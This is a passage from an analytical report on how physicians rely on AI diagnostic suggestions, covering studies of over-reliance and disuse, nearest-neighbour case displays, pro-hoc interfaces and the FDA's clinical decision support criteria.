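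Haubold and colleagues acknowledge that a similar-looking scan with a different diagnosis could lead a reader to change a correct answer to a wrong one. They consider this unimportant in their study because no resident did worse overall. But a resident who loses three correct diagnoses and gains ten also does better overall, so this result doesn't rule out such errors. The papers on the Siemens product don't report how many answers changed from right to wrong, although this could be counted because the same readers diagnosed the same scans twice. Nor do they report how well readers did when the nearest scans came from patients with another disease, which would show whether readers can recognise a misleading neighbour.

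The residents in Haubold and colleagues' study may have found it hard to reject wrong diagnoses. They could name up to three diseases per scan. With the software, each of them named the right disease about eight more times over the 50 scans, but the average number of wrong diseases they named barely changed, from 84.0 without it to 83.6 with it.

### Whether experience changes the benefit

The participants with the least training showed the largest improvement in any of these studies. The final-year students in Pogarell and colleagues' study did better with the software than the residents did without it. HealthExec reports that the least experienced clinicians also benefited most from the AI in the skin cancer study, though that finding was for AI support in general. Novices have more room to improve, and a labelled picture can show them a disease they have never encountered.

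The Viennese results don't fit this pattern. Across all readings, senior radiologists' accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.9% and residents' from 48.1% to 48.6%. Both changes are small enough to be chance. None of the senior radiologists specialised in lungs, which may be why they were no more accurate than the residents to begin with.

Experience should also matter because recognising a poor match requires knowledge of the diseases involved. In the study by Böttcher and colleagues, an expert with more than ten years of experience in chest CT considered the software relevant to the diagnosis in 27 of 28 cases, compared with about half for the residents. The researchers had expected the residents to find it more useful, and suggest that the residents had trouble interpreting the results. Yet the first result of the expert's search had a matching pattern in only 16 of 24 cases, a lower rate than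 either resident's. The expert may have known how to use an imperfect match, for example to exclude a disease. The ratings may also reflect reassurance, because the study counted the software as relevant even if all it did was make the reader more confident.

### Neighbours with and without a diagnosis

The systems also differed in how directly they suggested a diagnosis. Choe and colleagues' program showed the three most similar scans with their diagnoses, and readers chose from only four diseases. The Siemens product lists diseases in order of similarity. A reader allowed to name three diseases can copy the first three and be right whenever the correct one is among them. Neither Pogarell and colleagues nor Haubold and colleagues compare their readers with this strategy, so it isn't clear how much the images themselves contributed.

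The contextflow prototype labelled its stored scans by visual pattern, such as "honeycombing", rather than by disease. It then listed the diseases that can produce the pattern. Radiologists had to choose the diagnosis themselves, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Röhrich and colleagues recommend adding verified diagnoses to the database. That may not be enough, because the similar images in Tschandl and colleagues' study had diagnoses and didn't help.

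Choe and colleagues' readers do not seem to have simply copied the labels. According to Böttcher and colleagues, the software found scans from the patient's disease group 80% of the time. If that figure holds for the 80 test patients, always adopting a retrieved scan's diagnosis would have beaten the 60.9% that readers achieved using their own judgement. However, the test patients came from the software's own database, and the software might do worse with scans from another hospital.

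The readers also agreed with one another more often once they had the similar scans. Agreement (kappa, as in the bronchiolitis study) rose from 0.32 to 0.47. Choe and colleagues present this as a benefit, which it is when the retrieved diagnoses are correct, but the readers would also tend to agree if all eight saw the same three wrong diagnoses.

Researchers could separate the effect of the images from that of the labels by showing the same neighbours to two groups of physicians, with the diagnoses visible to only one group. The test would have to include patients whose nearest neighbours had a different disease, because a physician who compares the scans carefully and one who copies the label give the same answer when the neighbours' diagnosis is also the patient's.

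## How explanations lead physicians to trust too much or too little

The AI in the strep throat trial never made a mistake, so a physician who accepted every suggestion would have scored as well as one who checked each of them. To find out whether an explanation helps physicians catch errors, researchers have to include wrong suggestions and count the responses to them separately.

### Trust, agreement and appropriate reliance

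Stated trust is how much physicians say they trust a system when researchers ask them. Agreement is the share of the system's suggestions that they accept. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right suggestions and rejecting the wrong ones. Accepting a wrong suggestion is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.

Suppose three physicians review the same 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and each accepts 80 of the 100. In the table, a decision is correct if the physician accepts a right suggestion or rejects a wrong one.

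| Physician | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 100 |
| B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68 |
| C | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 60 |

Physician A makes no mistakes. Physician B accepts four out of five right suggestions and four out of five wrong ones, which someone could do without looking at the patients. Physician C does even worse, but all three have the same agreement rate. If a new display raised B's agreement from 80% to 84%, the number of correct decisions could rise to 72 or fall to 64, depending on whether the four extra suggestions B accepted were right or wrong.

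Agreement with a suggestion also doesn't show that the suggestion influenced the physician, who may have reached the same diagnosis alone. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people for a diagnosis before and after each suggestion. They classified the responses using a scheme from Schemmer and colleagues.

| First diagnosis | Suggestion | Person switches to the suggestion | Person keeps the first diagnosis |
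|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | over-reliance | correct self-reliance |
| wrong | right | correct reliance on the AI | under-reliance |

The scheme leaves out cases in which the first diagnosis and the suggestion are the same, because nobody can tell whether the suggestion had any effect. It yields two rates: how often people switch to the suggestion when they should, and how often they keep their first diagnosis when they should. An explanation that raises one rate and lowers the other has only made people more or less willing to follow advice.

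### How similar cases can mislead

An explanation can help a physician reject a wrong suggestion only if it looks different when the suggestion is wrong. A program that shows only cases with the suggested diagnosis, as Hou and Wang's did with outcomes, removes most of that difference. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 1,000 stored dengue patients had exactly the findings typical of chikungunya. If the program wrongly suggests dengue for a patient with those findings, the physician sees three of these 20 perfect matches and doesn't learn that most stored patients with the same findings had chikungunya. A larger case base makes the problem worse because it contains more cases that match any wrong answer.

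Physicians can also mistake closeness for correctness. A "100% match" means that two records are the same, which doesn't guarantee that the two patients have the same disease. Suppose that 60% of all patients with a certain record have dengue and 40% have chikungunya. If the program finds one stored patient with that record, the chance that this patient and the new one have the same disease is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

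The diagnosis of a perfect match would be right only slightly more than half the time, and a physician who always guessed dengue for this record would do better. Storing more patients wouldn't make a single match more reliable, because the recorded findings don't distinguish the two diseases. The program would need another finding that distinguishes them.

The third mistake is to read the share of neighbours with a disease as the patient's probability of having it. Even with many neighbours, this works only if the diseases are about as common in the case base as among the physician's patients. Suppose a hospital has stored 500 dengue and 500 chikungunya patients, and a clinic in a town with a chikungunya outbreak uses the hospital's program. Of every 1,000 clinic patients with one of these diseases, 100 have dengue. In both places, findings like the new patient's occur in 14% of dengue patients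 and 6% of chikungunya patients.

| | Dengue | Chikungunya | Share with dengue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stored patients | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Stored patients with findings like these | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| All clinic patients | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Clinic patients with findings like these | 14 | 54 | 21% |

If the program picks ten neighbours from the 100 similar stored patients, about seven will have had dengue, so the screen shows 70%. But the probability that a patient at this clinic has dengue is 21%. The suggestion of dengue is therefore probably wrong, even though the program measured similarity correctly and the neighbours' diagnoses are all accurate.

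If the program knows how common each disease is at the clinic, it can correct the figure:

$$\text{odds for this patient} = \text{odds among neighbours} \times \frac{\text{odds of the disease at the clinic}}{\text{odds of the disease in the case base}}$$

Here the odds are 7 to 3 among the neighbours, 1 to 9 at the clinic, and even in the case base, so the corrected odds are 7 to 27, or a probability of 21%. The correction assumes that each disease looks the same in both places, which may not hold if the hospital admits mainly severe dengue while the clinic sees mild cases. It also requires current odds for the clinic, which an outbreak can change within weeks.

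Designers often create this mismatch on purpose by balancing the case base so that a rare disease can win a vote. That helps the program find the disease but makes the vote share a worse guide to how likely the disease is.

### An experiment with common and rare diseases

People often neglect base rates, meaning how common a disease is before anyone considers the patient's findings. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of breast cancer screening in which 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer, but many people, including physicians, estimate close to 80%.

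In their own experiment, 46 people in the United Kingdom, most of them with little medical knowledge, diagnosed 120 invented patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue. Two random forests each made suggestions for 60 of the patients. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other on cases that were about 90% dengue, as might happen if someone collected the data during an outbreak. The researchers selected the patients so that exactly half of each forest's suggestions were right. Participants saw only the suggested disease, without any neighbours.

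| | Balanced training data | Mostly dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the suggestion was right and they had been wrong | 55% | 12% |
| Stood firm when the suggestion was wrong and they had been right | 58% | 75% |

With the forest trained mostly on dengue, participants resisted more of the wrong suggestions but also ignored nearly all the right ones that could have helped them. They seem to have noticed that the advice was one-sided and stopped following it, but it still affected their answers. A suggestion from this forest raised the odds that a participant would choose dengue over a cold by about 58%, while one from the balanced forest lowered those odds by about 21%. As the session went on, participants using the dengue-heavy forest also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its suggestion.

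The 12% probably makes participants look worse than they were. The instructions described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe, but the test patients came from a data set with equal numbers of all three diseases. Someone who took the instructions seriously would have rejected almost every suggestion of dengue. The study counted these rejections as under-reliance whenever dengue was the right answer, although rejecting such suggestions would be sensible in most European clinics.

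This suggests that a lopsided case base could lead physicians to trust a nearest-neighbour program too little or too much. If they notice that it keeps suggesting dengue, they may ignore it when it is right; otherwise, they may start to diagnose dengue too often. The experiment tested neither physicians nor k-NN, so this remains a guess.

### Longer explanations and greater acceptance

Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support*, tested how much an explanation should include. Seven clinicians, none of them specialists in balance disorders, used a prototype that gave a diagnosis after they entered the findings of invented patients with dizziness or falls. The diagnosis was wrong for four of the eight patients, and the researchers had warned the clinicians that the prototype could make mistakes.

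Four clinicians saw a fuller explanation, which listed the patient's history, symptoms and examination results. The other three saw only the examination results. Neither version included neighbours. One clinician assessed only four patients, so there were 52 decisions in total.

| | Fuller list | Shorter list |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 12 of 13 (92%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 11 of 15 (73%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
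| Agreement | 23 of 28 (82%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Correct decisions | 16 of 28 (57%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |

Clinicians with the fuller list accepted more suggestions of both kinds than those with the shorter list, but made almost exactly the same share of correct decisions. The extra information made them more willing to follow the system but no better at judging when to follow it. Stated trust rose for three of the four clinicians with the fuller list and for one of the three with the shorter list.

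These numbers are too small to support a conclusion, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. Three of the seven clinicians accepted every suggestion they saw, two with the fuller list and one with the shorter, so differences between clinicians may affect acceptance more than the difference between lists.

The comments are more informative than the counts, because they show that both groups drew conclusions about the system's behaviour from the length of a list. The researchers had made up the diagnoses and explanations themselves, so no program had done any reasoning, and the fuller list only repeated what the clinicians had just typed in. Yet one clinician took that list to mean that an algorithm was applying the latest medical research, and another thought the system reasoned as physicians do. A third accepted a wrong diagnosis, saying, "I guess this thing knows more than me." Clinicians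 with the shorter list assumed that the system ignored history and symptoms.

A list of the findings that the current patient shares with a stored dengue patient also repeats facts the physician already knows. It could persuade in the same way, although the stored patient's diagnosis and any differences between the two patients would be new information.

Each suggestion also came with a certainty percentage that the researchers had assigned at random. Clinicians accepted 21 of the 26 suggestions with a high percentage and 18 of the 26 with a low one. Four of the seven clinicians didn't understand what the figure meant, and one asked whether 19% was the chance that the diagnosis was correct. Clinicians would probably ask the same question about an unlabelled vote share.

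Bussone and colleagues conclude that fuller explanations promote over-reliance and shorter ones promote excessive self-reliance. Which of these does more harm depends on how often the system is right. Suppose 90 of every 100 suggestions were right and the clinicians still accepted right and wrong suggestions at the rates in the table. They would make about 14 wrong decisions per 100 with the fuller list and 28 with the shorter one, mostly by rejecting right suggestions. Half the suggestions in this study were wrong, which created many more opportunities for over-reliance than a good system would.

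### Following advice without trusting it more

Explanations can change behaviour without changing stated trust. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) asked 28 health workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors, to estimate the chance that a patient would soon have a heart attack. Participants read the patient's history and gave an estimate, then saw an AI prediction and estimated the chance again. Each participant did this for two patients, once with an explanation and once without.

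The explanation highlighted the past conditions that had influenced the prediction and named missing ones that would have changed it. It was a kind of feature attribution, and participants saw no similar patients. The researchers measured the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|F - I|}{|A - I|}$$

Here $I$ is the first estimate, $F$ is the final one and $A$ is the advice. The AI predicted a heart attack for both patients, which the researchers coded as 100%. A nurse who moves from 40% to 60% has covered 20 of the 60 points between her first estimate and the advice, so the weight is 0.33.

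The median weight was 0 without an explanation and 0.31 with one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But participants did not report more trust in the system with explanations, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the effect. Their confidence in their estimates also rose no more with an explanation than without one. Many were unhappy with the explanation. One doctor had expected it to make the decision easier but found that it made the process longer and more laborious.

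The study can't show whether the effect was good, because it didn't test explanations of wrong predictions. Both predictions were right, so moving towards them always brought a participant closer to the truth. The formula also doesn't account for direction, so a nurse who lowered her estimate from 40% to 20% in response to the advice would get the same weight of 0.33 as one who raised it to 60%.

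### Similar cases and wrong advice

The heartbeat study described earlier did show participants neighbours alongside wrong predictions. Participants accepted more of the right predictions and fewer of the wrong ones with neighbours than with feature attribution. A general change in willingness to follow advice can't explain both results. The study is the most direct evidence in favour of using similar cases as explanations, though it was small.

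Naiseh and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment that bears on the same question. Lu, in *Clinical decision support*, an entry in an online library of trust experiments, describes the set-up. Medical professionals checked prescriptions with a mock-up resembling the software they normally used. Clicking on a prescription brought up the patient's profile and the AI's recommendation to accept or reject it. Some recommendations were right and others wrong. The researchers compared five conditions:

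- no explanation
- a local explanation, which covers the individual recommendation
- a global explanation, which covers how the model works in general
- a counterfactual explanation
- an example-based explanation

This design can separate the effect of examples from that of explanations in general. Lu warns that any of the explanations may lead to over-reliance, but gives no results for the individual types. The entry classifies the measurement as self-reported, and Panigutti and colleagues' results show why a change in stated trust can't be treated as a change in behaviour. Checking a prescription is also a narrower task than diagnosis, since the professional judges one proposal and doesn't have to think of alternatives.

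*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) summarises a larger body of work on wrong advice, including a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written cases. Predictions from systematically biased models made their diagnoses less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent the harm. Those explanations did not show similar cases, which might have worked better. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that clinicians will spot a biased model when they see an explanation.

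One reason people trust a system too much may be that they defer to its authority when its explanation conflicts with what they know. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, describe an experiment in which an explanation contradicted known medical facts. Some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". A neighbour that doesn't resemble the patient should also be a warning, but a physician who thinks this way will assume that the program has found a resemblance too subtle to see.

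### Help in uncertain cases

Explanations may still be useful to physicians who are unsure. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, studied CORONET, a program that recommends whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. The 23 participants, most of them doctors, made this decision for ten invented patients. They saw a recommendation and a severity score for every patient. For the last five, they also saw an explanation, which consisted of a bar chart of the findings that had influenced the score and a plot of all the patients used to build the model.

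In the plot, each past patient was a dot coloured by that patient's outcome, and a star marked the new patient. The program arranged the dots by predicted score, so two patients with no symptoms in common could be side by side, even though the plot looks like a display of neighbours. The plot did show that some patients with low scores had died, which a list of supporting cases leaves out.

The program wrongly recommended discharge for one patient in each half. It assessed only the severity of COVID-19, but both patients needed admission because of complications linked to their recent chemotherapy. Of the 23 participants, 15 (65%) accepted the wrong advice without the explanation and 11 (48%) accepted it with the explanation.

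The study can't show whether the explanation caused this apparent improvement, because the two patients had different complications and the one presented with the explanation always came later. About half or more of the participants accepted a discharge that their own knowledge of cancer treatment should have made them question. Neither part of the explanation could have alerted them, because the model didn't take chemotherapy complications into account.

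Wysocki and colleagues worry that the explanation could add to over-reliance, partly because of decision times. Participants who agreed with the program took a median of 38 seconds with the explanation and 48 without it. Those who disagreed took 84 seconds with it and 61 without, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that people looked for confirmation and stopped once they found it. Practice could also have made the later decisions faster, but it wouldn't explain why disagreement seemed to take longer with the explanation.

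Twelve of the 23 participants rated the program more helpful for cases they were unsure about when it included an explanation, and five rated it less helpful. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the ratings measure how much help participants felt they got. A physician with no firm opinion plausibly benefits from seeing which findings matter, but is also the least able to tell when the program has overlooked something.

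### When physicians ignore good advice

Disuse, meaning the rejection of correct advice, may be a more common failure than over-reliance, although over-reliance gets most of the attention. Bjelogrlic and colleagues report that Cabitza and colleagues (2026) studied systems that give a second opinion and found that disuse was more frequent and more consequential than over-reliance, and that appropriate reliance was well below chance.

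Physicians can do worse than chance when they disagree with a program, simply by keeping their own diagnosis too often. Suppose a physician and a program disagree about 100 patients, each of whom has one of two diseases, and the program is right about 70 of them. The physician keeps the original diagnosis 80% of the time, whoever is right. The final diagnosis is then correct for 24 of the 30 patients the physician had right and 14 of the 70 the program had right, 38 in total. Tossing a coin would give 50, and always following the program would give 70.

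If the program were right about only 30 of the 100, the same physician would make 62 correct diagnoses. So we can't tell whether this habit is too cautious or too trusting without knowing how often the program is right when the two disagree. Warning physicians about over-reliance could make diagnoses worse if the program is usually right and physicians already ignore it.

Expertise also matters. Lack and colleagues describe experiments on skin conditions by Xu and colleagues, which compared several forms of explanation, including text written by language models. Lay people followed wrong advice more readily than experienced physicians did. This fits the idea that people need medical knowledge to notice when an explanation doesn't suit the patient. It is also a reason to be cautious about von Felten and colleagues' results, since physicians might have handled the rare disease differently.

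However, experience doesn't fully protect physicians from accepting wrong advice. Most of the participants who accepted CORONET's wrong recommendations to discharge patients were working clinicians who treated cancer patients. Bjelogrlic and colleagues also cite a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in which training in AI did not eliminate over-reliance among physicians who used a language model for diagnosis. And experts who resist wrong advice may be resisting advice in general, which would be closer to the disuse that Cabitza and colleagues found.

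### Whether written cases predict behaviour in clinics

Almost all of this evidence comes from people responding to written cases. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that such studies can poorly reflect how clinicians would use the same system at work. Participants usually have to accept or reject a suggestion, while a physician can follow it in part. The studies also often remove everything except the decision the AI was built to make.

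A program might suggest dengue for a patient who has chikungunya. In a study, a physician who accepts the suggestion counts as over-relying on it. In a clinic, the same physician might order a dengue test, avoid ibuprofen until the result arrives and then correct the diagnosis. The wrong suggestion would have led only to an extra test and some delay. Discussing research showing that AI can mislead clinicians, Sivaraman and colleagues point out that the advice might still prompt a test or an early follow-up visit that helps the patient.

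Suggestions can also appear at a different point in a hospital than in a study. Study participants typically read the case, see the AI's advice and then decide. A hospital might install the same program so that its advice appears after the physician has placed an order, when it is too late to be of much use. Physicians may also find uses that a study doesn't measure, such as showing an explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to a colleague. One nurse in Panigutti and colleagues' study thought the program could help nurses argue for keeping a patient in hospital when doctors wanted to discharge them.

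Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring trust and reliance, but in studies that are closer to ordinary work. For example, radiologists could write a diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient. Their position paper doesn't compare the same clinicians' reliance in a study and at work, so it doesn't show how much the two differ.

Physicians could also check suggestions less carefully in practice than in the study. Bussone and colleagues warned their participants about errors and then gave them a wrong suggestion for every second patient. A physician who has seen fifty right suggestions in a row, and has ten minutes for the next patient, has less reason to check the next suggestion.

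## Interfaces that make physicians check the suggestion

A physician who sees the program's suggestion first can accept it without looking at the neighbours. Some designers therefore ask for the physician's own diagnosis before showing any cases, and a few never show the suggestion.

### Similar cases in place of a verdict

In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) do both. They call the result a pro-hoc explanation, from the Latin for "instead of that", because the past cases replace the machine's answer. They suspect that ready-made answers make physicians dependent on the machine and erode their skills, but acknowledge that this still needs strong evidence.

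In a test of the idea, ten spine specialists and six orthopaedics residents each read 18 X-rays for fractured vertebrae. The physician first decided whether there was a fracture. The program then showed three past X-rays with known diagnoses: the two most similar ones that matched the physician's answer and the most similar one with the opposite diagnosis. The physician then gave a final answer. The table covers all 288 readings.

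| | Right after seeing the cases | Wrong after seeing the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 222 | 5 |
| Wrong at first | 11 | 50 |

Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.53). The researchers' test treats the two sets of answers as independent, although the same people read the same X-rays twice. A test based only on the 16 changed answers gives a p-value of about 0.21, which also doesn't rule out chance. The researchers estimate that detecting an effect this small would take about 6,000 readings.

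The physicians kept 50 of their 61 wrong diagnoses, even though each time they had just seen a similar X-ray with the opposite diagnosis. No group looked again without seeing similar cases, so some of the 11 corrections may have come from the second look alone. The study also didn't compare pro-hoc explanations with an ordinary AI verdict, so it can't show whether they reduce over-reliance.

Physicians' ratings of the cases were more favourable than their diagnostic results. They gave the cases one of the top two ratings on a four-point usefulness scale in 62% of readings. When their confidence changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell. Residents found the cases more useful than specialists did, but judging from the published rates, residents corrected one diagnosis and changed three from right to wrong, while specialists corrected ten and changed two from right to wrong. The residents'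 four changes are too few to show that the cases harmed them, but they don't support the paper's suggestion that less experienced readers may benefit more.

The paper also claims that the program helped specialists avoid one mistake in every six readings. They made 180 readings, so this would mean 30 avoided mistakes, three times the number they corrected.

### A majority that always agrees with the physician

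The problem with showing two cases for the physician's answer and one against it is that physicians see a 2 to 1 majority for whatever answer they already had. Suppose two physicians see the same dengue patient, whose record is 11111. The first suspects dengue, so the program shows D1 and D3, with C3 as the opposing case. The second suspects chikungunya, so the program shows C3 and either C1 or C2, with D1 or D3 as the opposing case.

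The program set that majority before it compared any findings, so the count is not evidence about the patient. Showing the same number of cases for each diagnosis would avoid this. The display should also include the distances, because the second physician's extra chikungunya case differs from the patient in two findings, while the first physician's dengue cases differ in only one.

Even a balanced display can mislead physicians. Two clinicians who had helped design the program examined some of the X-rays for the paper. One patient had a fracture that is hard to see on a plain X-ray, and the most similar past cases had no fracture. Another patient had no fracture, but the most similar past case had one. Cabitza and colleagues consider missing a fracture more serious, because the patient may go untreated, while a false alarm usually leads to another scan.

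The cases seemed most useful when the fracture was hard to recognise and the program found a case with the same pattern. In another example, it found a match for a type that makes up only 3% of fractures, but experts recognise that type easily and needed little help.

### Asking for evidence against a hypothesis

In a prototype for thyroid disease, the physician can test one diagnosis after another. Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for Complementarity*, describe how it works:

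1. The physician examines the patient's data and chooses a hypothesis: an overactive thyroid, an underactive thyroid or neither.
2. The physician asks for up to ten similar cases and up to ten counterexamples for each of the other two diagnoses.
3. The program shows these beside the patient's values, with a chart of influential features if the physician wants one.
4. The physician makes a diagnosis or tries another hypothesis.

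Each counterexample is a counterfactual that changes a few of the patient's values. In the example on the screen, the patient's level of TSH, a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is 0.1. Raising it to 6.2 or 8.0, with small changes to other values, makes the model classify the patient as having an underactive thyroid. The physician learns that this alternative diagnosis depends mainly on one blood test.

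Software called DiCE generates both the counterexamples and the "similar cases" rather than retrieving past patients, and the model supplies their diagnoses. If the model is wrong about a group of patients, the generated cases will repeat its error, whereas a retrieved patient has a diagnosis that someone made independently of the model. Generated cases should be labelled as synthetic, as they should be in a case base. A nearest-neighbour program could keep the same four steps and retrieve the closest real patient for each diagnosis.

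Withholding the model's classification can also hide useful information. Suppose the physician enters "neither", but the model would classify the patient as having an overactive thyroid. A counterexample for an overactive thyroid then needs no changes to the patient's data, because the model already classifies the patient that way. Even an interface that never gives recommendations should show the physician this disagreement.

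One endocrinologist tried the prototype in a 90-minute workshop, which Rubegni and colleagues did not intend as an evaluation. He liked the idea and thought three examples would be enough when the thyroid seemed normal, but wanted more, perhaps five, when disease was likely. In earlier interviews about lung nodules, clinicians preferred one example for each of five groups of possible causes. One example per group would also suit a program that covers hundreds of diseases and can't show a counterexample for each.

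### Letting the physician define similarity

Pathologists searching for similar tissue images may care about different features at different moments. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) presents tools that let pathologists refine a search by selecting part of an image, pointing to good examples or asking for more or less of a visual feature. Pathologists trusted the search more with these tools and were no less accurate. Greater trust is welcome if the search finds better cases, but it could be a problem if it comes from pathologists having steered the search towards what they expected.

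Steering can produce the answer a physician already expects. In the dengue example, a physician who suspects chikungunya might say that joint pain matters most. Tripling its weight, as in the earlier table, changes the suggestion from dengue to chikungunya. Letting the physician dismiss a neighbour has a similar effect. If the physician dismisses D3, three cases tie for the last place, and a random choice among them gives chikungunya two times in three.

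The physician may have good reasons for either adjustment, but the program should keep the original result on the screen and show what the adjustment changed. Otherwise, the physician could mistake the new list for independent support.

### What a hundred neighbours did to physicians' reasoning

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians use different kinds of information about similar patients when treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. A neural network trained on intensive care records found each patient's 100 nearest neighbours, and the researchers used these neighbours to build seven displays.

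Twenty-five physicians in advanced training planned treatment for four complicated real cases while thinking aloud. Each physician saw a different display for each of three patients and no AI information for the fourth. The main treatments were fluids, diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

| Information on the screen | What physicians did |
|---|---|
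| Findings the patient shared with most neighbours | No visible effect |
| Findings that set the patient apart | Four of the five who saw one patient's unusual history of heart valve disease looked for further evidence |
| A possible treatment | 12 of 19 considered diuretics for one patient, compared with 1 of 6 who saw no AI information |
| How often other physicians had chosen a treatment | Some reconsidered an unpopular plan, and others felt reassured by a popular one |
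| A difference in outcomes between treatments | Some used it to choose between plans they were already considering |

The first two rows are the most relevant to a nearest-neighbour display. The list of shared findings had no visible influence here, although such a list is the most obvious way to explain why the program chose a neighbour. The patient with the history of valve disease had a recent heart scan that showed none, and the unusual findings made physicians resolve this contradiction. After checking other signs, they concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians who saw no AI information for her gave more than a litre.

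The study did not measure the quality of decisions, so it cannot show whether those bolder decisions were better. Only five or six physicians saw each combination of patient and display.

The findings of a treatment study apply only partly to diagnosis. Several treatments can be reasonable for the same patient, and a physician can give a little fluid, watch the response and adjust. But the patient has a particular disease whether or not the physician finds it. One participant's remark about a plan, "Nobody did that", was therefore about medical custom. If a diagnostic system showed that none of the similar patients had chikungunya, that would be evidence about the patient's disease, provided the stored diagnoses were reliable.

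Outcomes are also harder to interpret than diagnoses. If physicians gave vasopressors mainly to the sickest of the 100 neighbours, the treated patients could have died more often than the untreated ones even if the drugs helped. The cue about unusual findings avoids this problem and would be easy to adapt. In the dengue example, a program could point out that the patient has severe joint pain, which only one of the three stored dengue patients had.

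The number of examples may also matter. Sivaraman and colleagues discuss two earlier experiments that compared examples with feature explanations. Examples led to better decisions in the first but worse decisions in the second, which used chest X-rays. The first experiment showed several examples and whether the AI had been right about each, while the second showed a single similar image. The experiments also used different tasks, so the number of examples is a plausible but untested explanation for the opposite results.

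### Common designs and the cost of checking

Cálem, Moreira and Jorge (2024), in *Intelligent systems in healthcare*, surveyed 42 interfaces that explain AI predictions and could be used for medical diagnosis. Only two let clinicians analyse the data before seeing a prediction: one for diagnosing tinnitus, and the prescription software from Naiseh and colleagues' experiment. Feature contributions were the most common explanation, even though studies with medical experts had given mixed results.

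Many of the interfaces can show similar cases, either as a list of the closest matches or as dots on a map that users click to open a record. Cálem and colleagues recommend letting users explore cases with other diagnoses too. None of the 42 interfaces lets users contest an answer by registering a disagreement that the system responds to. The survey covered only interfaces that use an explanation algorithm, so it may have missed programs that just retrieve cases.

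Designers may have practical reasons for showing the answer immediately. With a pro-hoc display, physicians consider every patient twice, and in the X-ray study this produced a net gain of six correct diagnoses in 288 readings, or one in 48. If looking at the three cases takes 30 seconds, each additional correct diagnosis requires 24 minutes of physicians' time. The residents in Haubold and colleagues' lung-scan study spent about five extra minutes per additional correct diagnosis.

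A program could save time by showing the cases only when the physician finds the patient difficult. This fits the X-ray study, in which physicians rated the cases as more useful for harder X-rays and were usually less accurate when they felt less confident. But this approach would miss confident mistakes, which physicians are least likely to check without prompting. Also showing cases for a random sample of the patients physicians find easy would catch some of these mistakes and show how common they are.

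Timing also affects how welcome information is. Several physicians in the sepsis study wanted to form their own impression before the program pointed out anything unusual. One physician would look into an unusual heart rate only if the patient failed to improve. A diagnostic program could likewise interrupt only when there is a reason, such as a new test result that changes the neighbours.

### The US test for independent review

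In the United States, the design of the display can determine whether the software is a medical device, because independent review is one of four conditions for escaping device regulation. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as the FDA explains. The version of the guidance that the FDA (2026) issued on 29 January lists the conditions, and the software must meet all four:

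1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart recordings and genetic sequences.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

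The first condition excludes every program in this report that analyses X-rays, lung scans, skin images or heartbeats. Those programs are devices no matter how well their suggestions are explained. The dengue program could qualify because it uses symptoms and a laboratory result.

The third condition favours a list of options over a single diagnosis. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It would be hard to argue that only one is appropriate for the patient with the record 11111, so listing both dengue and chikungunya would be safer legally as well as medically.

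For the fourth condition, the guidance gives examples that resemble a nearest-neighbour display. A program that passes compares the daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease with those of people of similar age and disease severity, and points out days with missing data. A program that ranks treatments for depression fails because it doesn't provide the full reports of the studies it uses or identify those that best match the patient. Another, which recommends follow-up after a mammogram, was trained on 100,000 cases but fails because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, describe its data in enough detail or show which variables mattered most.

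The guidance does not discuss nearest neighbours by name. The table applies its recommendations to the dengue program.

| What the guidance recommends | What the dengue program would show |
|---|---|
| Intended users and patients | Physicians assessing suspected dengue or chikungunya when there is time to review the cases |
| Required inputs and their quality | The five findings, with the cut-offs for "severe" pain and "low" platelets |
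| The general method in plain language | How it counts differences, the weights, the number of neighbours and the tie rule |
| The underlying data | Where and when the six patients fell ill, how their diagnoses were confirmed, and which diseases are missing |
| Validation results | Accuracy for each disease in patients outside the case base |
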